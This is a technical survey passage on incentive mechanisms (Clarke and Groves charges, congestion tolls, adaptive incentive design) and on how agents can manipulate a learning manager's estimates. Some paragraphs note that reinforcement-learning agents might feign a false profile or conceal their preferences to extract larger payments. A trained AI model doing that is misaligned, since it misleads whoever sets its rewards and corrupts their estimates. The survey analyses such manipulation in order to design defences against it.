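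No single charge works in both cases. If the charge is below 6, A runs the task, and the group loses 4 if the task is harmful. If the charge is above 6, A doesn't run it, and the group misses a gain of 6 if the task is harmless. Zhang and colleagues' method would not help, because it estimates B's rewards relative to the average of L and R. It would put L at 0.5 and R at −0.5 in every row of the table. B would appear equally well off whatever A did, so the manager would charge A nothing.

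The manager could tell the two cases apart if it saw B's raw reward or received an honest report of it, since B gets 1 instead of 11 when the task is harmful. The methods in the previous section use this information.

The manager could also use prior knowledge about one of B's options. Suppose it knows that B can leave and get 0 whatever A does. B would then need a payment of more than 11 to leave when A does not run the task, but only more than 1 when A runs a harmful one. The difference of 10 is the harm that A's task does to B. Similarly, if the manager knows that a stopped machine is worth nothing to anyone, it can recover the full values of 5, 3 and 1 from how A, B and C set their switches, and then work out that three Xs are best.

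The manager could also let B pay to stop the task. If the task is harmful, B will pay any price below 10, and if it is harmless, B will pay nothing. The harm is now a difference between two of B's own options, so the manager can measure it by varying the price. Direct bargaining between A and B would reveal less, because B would only have to offer A slightly more than 6. That would show that the harm was greater than 6, but not that it was 10.

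### Pricing a known externality

If the manager knows how agents affect one another, it can charge them for the harm they cause without knowing what each agent wants. William Sandholm applied this idea to road tolls in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002). The planner knows how the delay on each street depends on traffic, but not how much each driver values the trip. It can count the drivers on each street and charge them, but it cannot track individuals.

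The VCG mechanism does not suit this problem. The planner would ask drivers for their values and assign them routes, but a driver assigned a slow route could take a faster one without the planner noticing. Tolls that treat all drivers alike also cannot always give them a dominant strategy. If identical drivers had the same dominant route, they would all take it, even when the best outcome requires them to spread out.

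Sandholm instead sets a toll for each street that changes with traffic. Write $u$ for the number of drivers on a street and $c(u)$ for the delay. The basic version of the toll is

$$p(u) = u\,c'(u),$$

the extra delay that one more driver causes each driver, multiplied by the number of drivers. This is the externality at current traffic.

Suppose 100 people can each take either a narrow road, where the trip takes $u/2$ minutes when $u$ people use it, or a wide road, where it always takes 40. Without tolls, 80 of them take the narrow road. Both trips then take 40 minutes, for a total of 4,000. The best split puts 40 people on the narrow road, where the trip then takes 20 minutes, and lowers the total to 3,200.

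If every driver values time equally, the toll can be expressed in minutes, as $u/2$ on the narrow road and zero on the wide one. With 80 drivers on the narrow road, the toll starts at 40, so people begin to leave, and the toll falls as they do. Once 40 drivers remain, the narrow road takes 20 minutes and its toll is worth another 20. Together these equal the time on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching. If the planner had kept the toll at 40, the narrow road would have emptied and the total would have returned to 4,000.

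The planner does not need to know how many people want to drive. If only 60 did, the same rule would put 40 of them on the narrow road, which is again the best split. People who value the trip at less than 40 minutes of their time would stay at home, as they should, because one more driver on either road adds 40 minutes to the group's total travel time.

Sandholm's guarantee concerns where behaviour settles, and it holds for any gradual adjustment that meets two main conditions: routes with higher payoffs tend to gain drivers, and traffic keeps changing until nobody would gain by switching. Drivers look only at current delays and tolls. With the toll, switching routes changes a driver's own payoff by as much as it changes the group's total, so the drivers' adjustments keep raising the total.

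A team reward has the same property, but agents can still stop at an outcome that is only locally best. Sandholm rules this out by requiring that the delay curves are not too concave, formally $u\,c''(u) > -2c'(u)$. Under this condition, the total has a single peak, and traffic reaches it from any starting point. A delay that rises at a steady or increasing rate satisfies the condition. The switch example fails this kind of condition because three Xs and three Ys are separate peaks.

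Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extends the method beyond simple road networks. The payoff from action $i$ is $F_i(x) + \theta_i$, where $x$ describes how many agents take each action and $\theta_i$ is the agent's private taste for action $i$. The planner charges

$$P_i(x) = -\sum_j x_j \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the harm that one more agent taking action $i$ would do to all the others. If the total of the shared payoffs, $\sum_i x_iF_i(x)$, is concave, behaviour converges to the best outcome whatever the agents' tastes are. Once it has settled, each agent pays the same transfer as under VCG.

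This works because the planner knows $F$, which contains all the effects agents have on one another, while the unknown taste $\theta_i$ concerns only the agent's own action. The planner can also include known harm to outsiders, such as pollution. But if the harm to B from A's task is private, as in the earlier example, the planner cannot calculate the charge.

With Clarke charges, B could exaggerate its value to increase its refund when A, B and C shared the manager's revenue equally. Sandholm's model avoids this problem because each agent is a negligible part of a large population, so the planner can return the revenue in equal shares without changing anyone's incentives. This would not hold for a manager with only a few agents.

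Sandholm's planner can also stop adjusting the tolls once traffic has settled. In the road example, it could fix the toll at 20, and traffic would still return to the best split after a disturbance. The manager would then have a fixed rule to commit to, but would have to adjust the toll again if demand changed.

### Tolls that change slowly or rest on incomplete data

Sandholm's main model lets tolls follow traffic continuously. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, use gradual updates on a set of parallel roads, while drivers arrive and leave at random. If $X_i$ is the traffic on road $i$, $P_i$ its toll and $\ell_i$ its delay function, the next toll is

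$$(1-a)P_i + a\,X_i\,\ell_i'(X_i).$$

Each update moves the toll a fraction $a$ of the way toward the current externality. With 80 drivers on the narrow road, the externality is 40, so if $a = 0.1$ and there is no toll at the start, the first update would raise the toll to 4. Each road's update uses only that road's traffic and delay function.

The tolls must change much more slowly than the traffic, so that drivers can treat them as fixed. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that traffic and tolls then stay close to a single equilibrium on average. If a fraction $\mu$ of the traffic leaves in each step and $a$ is the step size of the toll updates, the expected squared distance from that equilibrium is eventually of order $\mu + a/\mu$. Smaller toll updates reduce the $a/\mu$ term, but random arrivals and departures still cause some fluctuation.

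The resting point is also only approximately the best outcome, because drivers usually choose the cheapest road but sometimes a more expensive one. The gap shrinks as they choose the cheapest road more reliably.

The result suggests that a manager can keep changing its payments without disrupting the agents' learning, as long as it does so slowly. But the result relies on drivers being myopic and individually negligible. An agent that made up a large share of the traffic could influence its own future tolls.

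Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, considers a planner that sees only the total traffic on each road. The planner knows what delay costs each type of driver and how many drivers of each type there are, but not which types are on each road, so it cannot measure the current externality. Suppose a minute of delay costs some drivers 0.5 and others 1.5. Another minute of delay on a road with 50 drivers costs them 25 in total if they are all low-cost and 75 if they are all high-cost.

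Fujishima solves this by working out the best outcome in advance and setting tolls as if each road already had its best mix of drivers. These tolls are generally wrong while traffic is adjusting but correct at the best outcome. In one example, half the drivers are low-cost and half are high-cost, and each of two roads has a delay equal to its share of the traffic. The best outcome puts all the low-cost drivers and a sixth of the high-cost drivers on the first road, and the rest on the less crowded second road. The planner therefore sets tolls as if a unit of delay costs the average driver about 0.64 on the first road and 1.5 on the second.

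Charging the true current externality can be less reliable than Fujishima's tolls. If both types split evenly between the roads, the delays and true externalities are equal, so nobody gains by switching, even though the total cost of delay is about 4% above the minimum. Fujishima's tolls here are about 0.32 on the first road and 0.75 on the second, which gives drivers a reason to move. The problem with true-externality tolls may be small in practice, because the even split is unstable and only some starting points lead to it.

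Fujishima's draft proves that traffic always converges to the target, but the proof covers only two types of driver, two separate roads and one model of how drivers adjust. The planner also has to know the drivers' costs in advance, so the method does not help a manager whose agents have private valuations. The draft does show that a manager that already knows the best outcome may not need an accurate charge at every moment.

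### Learning payments for a chosen outcome

Adaptive incentive design is useful when the planner knows which actions it wants but not which payments will produce them. Suppose a household uses 2 units of electricity with no extra charge and 1.5 units with a charge of 1 per unit. If its response is linear, a charge of 3 per unit will reduce its use to 0.5. A planner with a target of 0.5 can therefore find the right charge without knowing the household's total benefit from electricity.

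Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, develop this method for agents that do not affect one another. The same researchers extend it to agents that do in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). Each agent $i$ chooses a number $x_i$ and has a private cost $\ell_i(x)$, which may depend on everyone's actions. The planner charges it a rate $p_i$ per unit, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choice. If the agent's best action is not at the limit of what it can choose, then

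$$\frac{\partial \ell_i(x)}{\partial x_i} + p_i = 0.$$

The planner knows the rate and sees the actions, so each response reveals the agent's marginal cost at one point.

To predict responses at other points, the planner assumes that marginal cost is a polynomial in the agents' actions, up to some degree. It then only has to estimate the coefficients, and with ten agents and a polynomial of degree two, there are 66 for each agent. Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the agents' utilities, so their method has to learn a separate value for every joint action. The polynomial model makes estimation much easier, but it has to be accurate.

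The planner alternates between two activities:

- **Probing.** It sets the rates at random, observes the responses and updates the coefficients by least squares, which finds the values that fit the data best.
- **Using the estimates.** It sets the rates that should lead the agents to the target actions and leaves the estimates unchanged.

It probes whenever its information falls below a threshold that rises over time. With the preferred setting, the number of probing rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}\log t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. Ignoring constants, probing takes up about 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million.

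Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the squared error in the coefficients then shrinks at the rate $t^{-1/2}$. They measure performance by summing the squares of each round's difference in social cost from the target, and this sum grows no faster than $\sqrt{t}\log t$. VCG-Learn's $T^{2/3}$ rate uses a different measure, so the smaller exponent here does not show better performance. Without the squares, the same result guarantees only a rate of about $t^{3/4}$.

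The guarantee requires the agents to play a Nash equilibrium in every round. The planner assumes that the curvature of their costs makes this equilibrium unique, so each set of rates leads to one predictable response. Equilibrium play in every round is a much stronger assumption than no-regret learning, because it excludes agents that are still adjusting to the last change in rates and agents that distort their behaviour to bias the planner's estimates.

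Random changes in the agents' costs also affect the actions that the planner uses to estimate those costs, which biases ordinary least squares. Vasileiou and colleagues correct this bias by setting the same rates three times during each probe. The planner combines two of the responses in the estimate so that their random errors don't reinforce each other, and uses the third to check that the actions are far enough from their limits.

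More data cannot correct a cost model of the wrong form. In one simulation, two agents had costs made up of cosines, and the planner approximated their marginal costs with a cubic polynomial. The error in its rates fell at first, then levelled off above zero.

Adaptive incentive design does not solve the problem of hidden harm. The polynomial model leaves out every part of an agent's cost that does not depend on its own action, which Vasileiou and colleagues describe as strategically irrelevant. If B's cost is $x_B^2 + 10x_A$, its marginal cost with respect to its own action is $2x_B$. The planner can therefore learn how to make B choose any given $x_B$ without learning that each unit of A's action harms B by 10. The planner does not need to know about this harm because its social cost function already specifies the target. In the main simulations, the target was 0.5 for each of three agents.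 A manager that wanted to maximise the agents' total reward would need some other way to find the target.

One version of the method has a structure that could reveal the harm. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, agents affect one another through a shared state, such as the level of pollution. Suppose B will give up 2 in profit to reduce pollution by one unit. If the damage is proportional to pollution and A's emissions count the same as B's, then five units from A cost B 10. Because the planner already knows how each agent's actions change the state, it could infer this cost from how B controls its own emissions. The planner does not use such estimates to calculate Groves charges, since it again starts with a known social cost.

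The method is designed to balance the budget. With full information, it can choose payments that lead to the target and add up to zero. When it has to learn the agents' costs, the average surplus or deficit shrinks toward zero over time. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for Groves payments, because the method relies on agents playing a Nash equilibrium rather than on making honesty a dominant strategy.

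Learning through a shared state can be very slow. The planner adds random changes to its payments and can infer the agents' costs only from their responses and the resulting changes in the state. If $n$ numbers describe the state, the best guaranteed rate for the average loss after $H$ periods is about $H^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Cutting the guaranteed loss to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many periods when $n = 1$ and 100 billion times as many when $n = 5$.

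## Stopping agents from manipulating the manager's estimates

Most methods that learn from agents' actions assume that agents are myopic, meaning that each responds only to its current payment. Only a forward-looking agent has reason to manipulate the manager, which means acting or reporting against its immediate interest to change what the manager believes and will pay later. Suppose B alone chooses the schedule, and the manager offers it 3.1 to run X. Y is worth 3 to B, so B gains 0.1 by accepting. But if B refuses, the manager may conclude that Y is worth more to B than it thought, and offer 4.1 next time. B would then have given up 0.1 once to gain an extra 1 in every later round.

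Economists call a version of this problem the ratchet effect. In a planned economy, a factory that beat its output target received a higher target the next year, so its director had a reason to hold production down. The planner could have promised not to use one year's output to set the next year's target, but would have been tempted to break the promise once the figures came in. A learned manager is designed to learn from such figures, so making this promise would defeat its purpose. Committing in advance to a learning rule does not solve the problem either, because a forward-looking agent can work out how the rule will respond to its behaviour.

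### Buyers who refuse good prices

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers an item to the same buyer in every round, at a price the buyer can accept or refuse. For example, each item might be worth 0.8 to the buyer, and the seller might set prices with a no-regret algorithm. A buyer who accepts every price up to 0.8 will soon face prices close to 0.8, but one who refuses every price above 0.1 will soon face prices close to 0.1 and keep about 0.7 per item. The algorithm still meets its guarantee, because no fixed price would have earned more than 0.1 per item from the second buyer.

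Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They prove that, whatever algorithm the seller uses, the shortfall is at least $T_\gamma/12$ for some buyers, where $T_\gamma$ is the sum of the buyer's discount factors, or roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, $T_\gamma$ is at most 100, so the bound is at most about 8, where no item is worth more than 1. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the bound is a twelfth of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round doesn't approach zero.

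The seller could keep the buyer honest by drawing every price at random. The buyer would then have no reason to refuse a good price, and the seller would learn what the items are worth. But once the seller used this knowledge to set prices, the buyer would again have a reason to refuse good ones.

### What a false belief is worth

Raj Kiriti Velicheti, Subhonmesh Bose and Tamer Başar introduced a game that puts numbers on this conflict in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*. A leader chooses an effort $u$ and a follower chooses an effort $v$. Both want the efforts to add up to a number $\zeta$, the follower's type, which only the follower knows. In one version, the costs are

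$$c_L = (\zeta - u - v)^2 + 2u^2 + v^2, \qquad c_F = (\zeta - u - v)^2 + v^2.$$

The follower's cost does not include the leader's effort, so the follower wants the leader to do more. In this version, the leader's best rule is to set $u$ to a fifth of its estimate of the type. The leader learns the type by watching the follower's actions, which it sees with random error.

The table shows the costs in a round when the true type is 1.

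| Leader's belief | What the follower does | $u$ | $v$ | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts in its immediate interest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Acts in its immediate interest | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | Acts like a type 5, to keep up the belief | 1 | 2 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 1.15 | Works slightly harder than it would like | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.414 | 0.308 |

If the leader believes the follower's type is 5, the follower can leave all the work to the leader, but the leader will notice and correct its belief. To prevent this, the follower would have to act like a type 5 in every round, and it would lose far more by doing so than it gains from the belief.

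Small lies, by contrast, can benefit the follower. In Güçlü and colleagues' analysis of the game, the follower's cost in this version is $2m^2 + 0.02(z-5)^2$, where $z$ is the leader's belief and $m$ is how far the follower departs from its immediate interest. Passing for a type 1.1 raises the first term by 0.005 per round and lowers the second by about 0.016. If the leader averages the types implied by past actions, and the follower distorts every action by the same amount, the best distortion for the follower is 1/13. This lowers the follower's cost by about 4% and raises the leader's by about 4% (last row of the table).

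Velicheti, Bose and Başar found that a leader can overcome its lack of information by exploring first and then committing to an estimate, provided that the follower is myopic. Güçlü and colleagues add a limit on manipulation, the budget $C_T$. It is the most that the follower's distortions may cost it over $T$ rounds, on average, which in this version means the expected sum of $2m^2$. The leader's regret here is its total extra cost compared with knowing the type. They prove that the lowest regret any leader can guarantee grows at the rate

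$$\max\{\log T, \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

The $\log T$ term comes from random error, not from manipulation. After $t$ observations the squared error in the estimate is about $1/t$, which sums to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. If the budget is below $\log T$, manipulation does not change how fast regret grows. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the regret. The follower in the last row spends about 0.012 per round throughout the game, and the leader loses about 0.014 per round as a result.

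The lower bound uses an imitation argument about two similar types, one of which would benefit from being mistaken for the other. If the leader can tell them apart accurately, the first type can mislead the leader simply by copying the second type's actions. The types can be similar enough that the first type gains more from the leader's mistake than it loses by copying. Learning both types too accurately would therefore give the first a reason to imitate the second, which would prevent the leader from learning both.

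A simple average of past observations achieves the best possible rate, and the leader doesn't need to know the budget. But Güçlü and colleagues fix the form of the incentive rule and vary only how the leader learns, so their result leaves open whether a different payment would remove the reason to manipulate.

They also describe a case where manipulation helps the leader. They raise the weight on the follower's effort in the leader's cost from 1 to 1.5, and the leader estimates the type from the latest action alone, which gives about 46% of the true value on average. The follower wants the leader to overestimate, so a little manipulation moves the estimate closer to the true value. A leader that averaged its observations properly would not need this correction. By their formula, the leader's average regret falls by only about 0.3% at best, and with a larger budget it rises above its original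 level. With a weight of 2, even a little manipulation hurts the leader.

### When pretending costs too much

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that earlier research made manipulation look too easy, because it usually assumed that an agent could claim a false profile and the regulator would believe it at once. In their model, a regulator pays travellers to choose a sustainable option, such as cycling. It infers each traveller's profile from past choices and pays more to those who are harder to persuade. Someone who likes cycling can pass for a driver, but only by taking the car on days when cycling would be better.

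They call this loss the cost of manipulation and compare it with the gain from larger payments. In round $t$, the gain is at most

$$R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)I}.$$

$R$ is the difference between what the largest and smallest payments are worth to the traveller during the pretence. $I$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a single choice can reveal about which profile the traveller is following. If profiles are hard to tell apart, $I$ is small and it takes a long time to build a false reputation. The regulator's uncertainty makes its payments less well targeted but also discourages pretence.

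For example, if a traveller would cycle 60% of the time when honest and 50% when pretending, $I$ is about 0.02. If pretending loses the traveller half of $R$ per round, the bound rules out a profit in the first 25 rounds. After about 100 rounds the bound reaches $R$, so it no longer restricts the gain. The result therefore suits policies that run for a short time or whose profiles are very similar.

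Araldo and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on Londoners' recorded travel choices. The data yielded three traveller profiles, which favoured cycling, public transport and driving and were offered £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively for cycling. Travellers with the cycling profile lost more than they gained by pretending to have a different one, but lying benefited them when the simulated regulator immediately believed the profile they claimed.

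The simulated travellers could only choose one false profile and follow it throughout. Araldo and colleagues defend this restriction as realistic because people rarely plan elaborate deceptions. But reinforcement learning searches for such plans, so a trained agent might pretend only until the regulator had misclassified it, then return to its preferred choices and pretend again when its payments began to fall.

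Both analyses imply that agents have a reason to imitate other types when the manager learns accurately, but they differ on whether manipulation leaves an agent better off. This is partly because the smallest possible lie is not the same size in each. The quadratic game has a continuous range of types, so the follower can choose a lie small enough to gain more than it loses. With only three profiles, a traveller has to behave quite differently to pass for someone else. A manager could therefore deter small lies by sorting agents into a few broad categories, although its payments would then fit each agent less well.

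### When a Groves manager is exposed

In the quadratic game, the follower gains from the leader's false belief because it does not bear the leader's cost. If it had to bear both costs, it would no longer want the leader to believe the type is 5, because the costs would then sum to 2, compared with 0.72 when the leader believes the truth. It would still prefer the leader to believe the type is about 1.67, which lowers the sum to 0.67, because the leader chooses its effort to minimise only its own cost. If the leader minimised the sum instead, the follower would want it to know the truth.

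A Groves payment has the same effect. Write $G_t$ for the group's true total in round $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ for the part of agent $i$'s transfer that it is not supposed to influence. If the manager pays each agent what the others really received, the agent's total over all the rounds is

$$\sum_t G_t + \sum_t h_{i,t}.$$

If nothing the agent does in any round can change the $h$ terms, the agent wants the group's total over the whole period to be as high as possible. When the manager uses its information to raise that total, the agent wants the manager to be well informed. Suppose B could persuade the manager that Y was the better schedule. In every later round, B would gain 3 if it received only its raw reward, but lose 1 if it were paid the true total.

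The lower bound of Amin and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies to a seller who maximizes revenue. A manager that maximizes only the total gains nothing by collecting the agents' money. But the agent must give future rounds the same weight as the manager does. If it ignores everything beyond the next few rounds, it may still mislead the manager to avoid an experiment whose benefits come later.

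Without a Groves payment, an agent may benefit from informing the manager or from keeping it uninformed. In *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2025) let an agent decide in advance how much of its private information to reveal. They show that self-interest can lead the agent to reveal information that lowers the manager's cost. But in one of their examples, when the manager is uninformed, its cost rises from 1 to 2.6 and the agent's falls from 3 to 2.6.

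**A learned $h$.** The Groves proof allows any $h$ that an agent cannot affect, but an agent can affect an $h$ that the manager learns from that agent's reports. Suppose the manager raises money by adding a fee to A's Clarke charge, set at 90% of the surplus that A's past reports imply. A values X at 5 and the charge is 4, so A's surplus before the fee is 1. If A always reports 5, the fee is 0.9 and A keeps 0.1. If A reports 4.1 from the start, X still wins and the charge is still 4, but the fee falls to 0.09 and A keeps 0.91.

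A's report doesn't affect its fee in the same round, so the rule would appear perfectly truthful in a test of single rounds. The problem appears only across rounds. Han and colleagues note that in a second-price auction, honesty remains a dominant strategy even if the seller sets the reserve price (the lowest price it will accept) wrongly. A seller can therefore experiment safely with reserve prices when bidders care only about the current auction. But if a bidder returns later and the seller uses that bidder's earlier bids to set the next reserve price, the bidder has a reason to bid low.

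An agent may also be able to influence the manager's estimate of what the others would have had without that agent. To learn what Y is worth to B and C, the manager runs Y for a few trial rounds. Suppose A leaves the machine in a bad state before each trial, so that B and C get 2 between them instead of 4. The manager later charges A 2 for X instead of 4, so A keeps 3 per round instead of 1.

If trial rounds carry no transfers, A loses nothing by spoiling them, because it gets nothing from Y anyway. If the manager pays A what B and C actually receive in the trials, A loses 2 for each trial it spoils but recovers that in one ordinary round. With one trial followed by 20 ordinary rounds, A loses 2 and saves 40.

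The group loses 2 in every spoiled trial, and it can lose more afterwards. If X were worth only 3 to A, the manager should run Y, but the false estimate would lead it to run X. In each round, A would pay 2 and keep 1, while the group would lose 1. Ignoring A's reports would not help, because the false estimate comes from honest reports by B and C.

A manager that bases payments on the others' estimated rewards under the chosen schedule, instead of their realised rewards, is open to the opposite distortion. If A can make B and C appear to get 1 from X when they get nothing, A's charge falls from 4 to 3.

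If a manager's score falls with every payment it makes, as the supply-chain manager's does, it has a reason to find the smallest payment that works. This gives agents a reason to seem hard to persuade, as B did when it refused 3.1.

Such agents may also be protecting themselves. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) shows that a manager that adapts its terms can manipulate an agent that uses any standard no-regret algorithm. The agent's efficient learning reveals its private information, and in the long run the manager can take its entire surplus. The paper's proposed algorithm tests whether the manager's behaviour is stable and protects the agent if it isn't. Capable agents are therefore likely to conceal what they want from a manager that tries to save money.

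### Fixed schedules and delayed updates

An agent benefits from manipulating the manager's estimates when the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. The manager can reduce that gain by making its payments respond less, or later, to the agent's actions.

A simple measure is to fix in advance when the manager will learn, which also keeps exploration separate from pricing, as in VCG-Learn. Amin and colleagues' version divides time into phases that double in length. In each phase, the seller first runs trials, offering every price a set number of times, and then uses the price that earned the most until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because its answers then do not affect future prices. It may still lie during the trials, but doing so means turning down items it wants, and longer trials increase that loss. The trials therefore have to be long enough both to measure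 demand and to deter lying.

A fixed schedule also gives agents time to adapt to one rule. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) explains that a no-regret learner comes close to a best response when the rule stays the same, but not necessarily when it keeps changing. The agents in that paper have no private information, so the result does not address honesty. A fixed schedule also does not prevent an agent from influencing what the manager learns at the scheduled times, so A could still spoil every trial of Y.

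Delay makes a lie pay off later, when an impatient agent cares less. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, calculate how long the delay must be. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent multiplies the value of each successive round by $\gamma$. If the manager waits

$$D = \left\lceil T_\gamma \log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon) \right\rceil, \qquad T_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

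rounds before it uses any observation, the agent will never give up more than $\varepsilon$ in a round to mislead it. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the delay is 47 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$, 691 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 9,211 when $\gamma = 0.999$. No delay is long enough for an agent that does not discount.

The agent can still mislead the manager slightly. If B is willing to give up 0.1 per round, it may refuse offers of up to 3.1 for switching to X, so the manager can learn B's true switching point of 3 only to within about 0.1. That error is manageable when the manager has one number to learn, but with many unknowns, small distortions can make an agent choose a quite different action, and the manager needs a learning method that tolerates such errors.

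In the simplest design, the manager runs $D$ copies of its algorithm in turn, which can multiply its regret by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues often do better by processing observations in batches. When a seller faces unknown demand, for example, the regret grows like $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$, where $T_\gamma$ reflects the agent's patience, so patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For some problems, they also handle an unknown discount factor by running several copies with increasingly long delays.

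*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses delay in a harder setting. The agent reports its private type, takes actions the manager cannot see, and may lie to steer the manager's learning. The manager sees only the reports and its own rewards. The delay makes the agent only approximately myopic, but the manager's regret still grows at a rate of about $\sqrt{T}$.

### Differential privacy and penalties for lying

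A manager can also limit how much any one report affects its decisions. Differential privacy, originally designed to protect personal data, formalizes this. A rule is $\eta$-differentially private if changing one entry in the data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, a single lie has little effect on what the manager does next.

Limiting the direct effect of one bid does not limit its total effect if other agents react. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, point out that a lie today slightly changes tomorrow's price, which may change tomorrow's bids and therefore later prices. They therefore use a pricing algorithm with a somewhat stronger guarantee. When several bidders compete, they also let each bidder see only its own results, so that a lie has fewer ways to affect the others.

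They also penalize lying. A false bid between the bidder's true value and the price doesn't hurt the bidder, because it doesn't change whether they buy. So in a few randomly chosen rounds the seller sets the price at random, and a bid far from the true value may then lose a good purchase or win a bad one. Bidders still aren't exactly honest, but their bids stay close enough to their values for the seller to learn from them. The seller's regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ if bidders are impatient or each takes part in only a small share of the rounds.

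Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, combine the same two ideas to make honesty exactly optimal. In each round, the manager usually applies a rule chosen by a private learning algorithm. With probability $\lambda$ it instead applies a commitment mechanism, a simple rule that leaves an agent worse off by at least $\beta$ for any lie. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium if

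$$\frac{\lambda\beta}{4\eta} \geq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how far ahead the agents look. The expected penalty, $\lambda\beta$, then outweighs anything an agent could gain by influencing later rounds.

The proof works backwards from the last round, when agents have no later rounds to influence. If an agent will be honest in every later round, the penalty is enough to make it honest in the current one. The proof assumes that the other agents report honestly whatever happened before. This rules out the chain reaction that worried Huang and colleagues, but it also makes the guarantee weaker than dominance. The proof also requires a finite or countable set of possible types with gaps between them, since otherwise an agent could tell lies too small to punish.

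The method can learn reserve prices for a VCG auction, but it can be slow. Huh and Kandasamy use Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm based on weights. Suppose agents discount each round by 1%, so that $\alpha$ is at most 100, lying lowers an agent's utility by at least 0.1 under the commitment mechanism, and the manager applies that mechanism a tenth of the time. Their condition then requires the weights to change so slowly that the manager would need almost five million rounds to put 95% of its weight on the better of two rules that differ by 0.1 per round.

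The manager's regret grows like $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha$ measures how far ahead the agents look. This is useful only if $\alpha$ is much smaller than $T$. Huh and Kandasamy show that part of this loss is unavoidable when a seller posts prices to a single buyer. If honesty is always the buyer's best policy, the revenue shortfall can be at least $\alpha/4$, which is $T/4$ for a buyer who cares equally about every round.

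Tiny gains in each round can also add up. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) addresses this for agents that train a shared model by sending gradients, changes to the model calculated from their own data. Earlier payment schemes for this kind of training limited how much an agent could gain by falsifying a gradient, but the incentive to do so stayed the same at every step. Under the new scheme, this incentive shrinks to zero as training continues, and an agent's total gain stays below a fixed limit if the others are honest.

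### Estimates that an agent cannot reach

Delay and privacy reduce an agent's influence, but both work poorly against patient agents. Patience doesn't matter if an agent can't influence its later $h$ terms. Amin and colleagues note that earlier research on pricing removed this kind of influence by assuming a new buyer in every round. The seller set each price from earlier buyers' behaviour, so no buyer could affect its own price. A manager with many separate groups of agents could similarly set A's $h$ from groups that A has never dealt with, but this works only if those groups resemble A's own.

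With a single group, leaving out A's data removes only A's direct influence. The spoiled trials show that the manager would also have to remove A's effect on B and C. One way is to run the trials of Y without A, which is also the case the Clarke charge refers to. In the example, the group loses nothing extra by doing this, because A gets nothing from Y. In general, the group loses whatever A would have contributed, and the manager needs separate trials for each agent whose charge it wants to estimate.

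A must not be able to affect the timing of these trials or leave anything behind that changes their result. If A can leave the machine in a bad state, the manager has to reset the machine before the trial. If B and C have learned to work around A, they need time to adjust before their rewards reflect what they could get without A. A short trial would understate that amount, and A would pay too little even if it had been honest.

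## Getting learning agents to settle on honest reports

Even if the manager fixes an exactly truthful rule and no agent can influence a later payment, agents that learn by trial and error may not settle on honest reports. Under the Clarke charge, B's payoff is zero whether it reports 3, 1 or 0 for Y, so experience gives it no reason to prefer the truth. But B's report affects A's charge. If B reports 1 instead of 3, A pays 2 instead of 4.

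### Why the losing bidder stays below its value

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this problem in auctions where software bids for people, as in online advertising. Each user tells their own agent what an item is worth, and the agents compete in a long series of second-price (Vickrey) auctions. The agents learn using multiplicative weights, a no-regret method that raises the weight of bids that would have paid well. The values stay the same throughout, and no agent bids above the value its user entered.

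When the values are 1 and 0.5, the high bidder soon wins every auction. With honest bids it would pay 0.5, but in the simulation it pays only about 0.27 on average.

At first both agents bid at random, so the low bidder sometimes wins. A bid of 0.5 is never worse for the low bidder than a smaller one, so it never becomes less likely. Whenever the low bidder bids 0.5, the high bidder would have earned 0.5 with any higher bid and little or nothing otherwise. The high bidder's learner therefore shifts its weight to bids above 0.5, and it makes only a limited number of lower bids before it wins every time. The low bidder then earns nothing whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5. Its average bid is slightly above 0.25 because larger bids won more often at the start and gained some weight.

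Both agents satisfy the no-regret standard, because neither could have earned more with a different fixed bid. They can still bid dishonestly because honesty is only weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid does better but many do equally well. The auction has many Nash equilibria in which the high bidder bids anything above 0.5 and the low bidder anything below it. The learners end up with a mixture of these equilibria.

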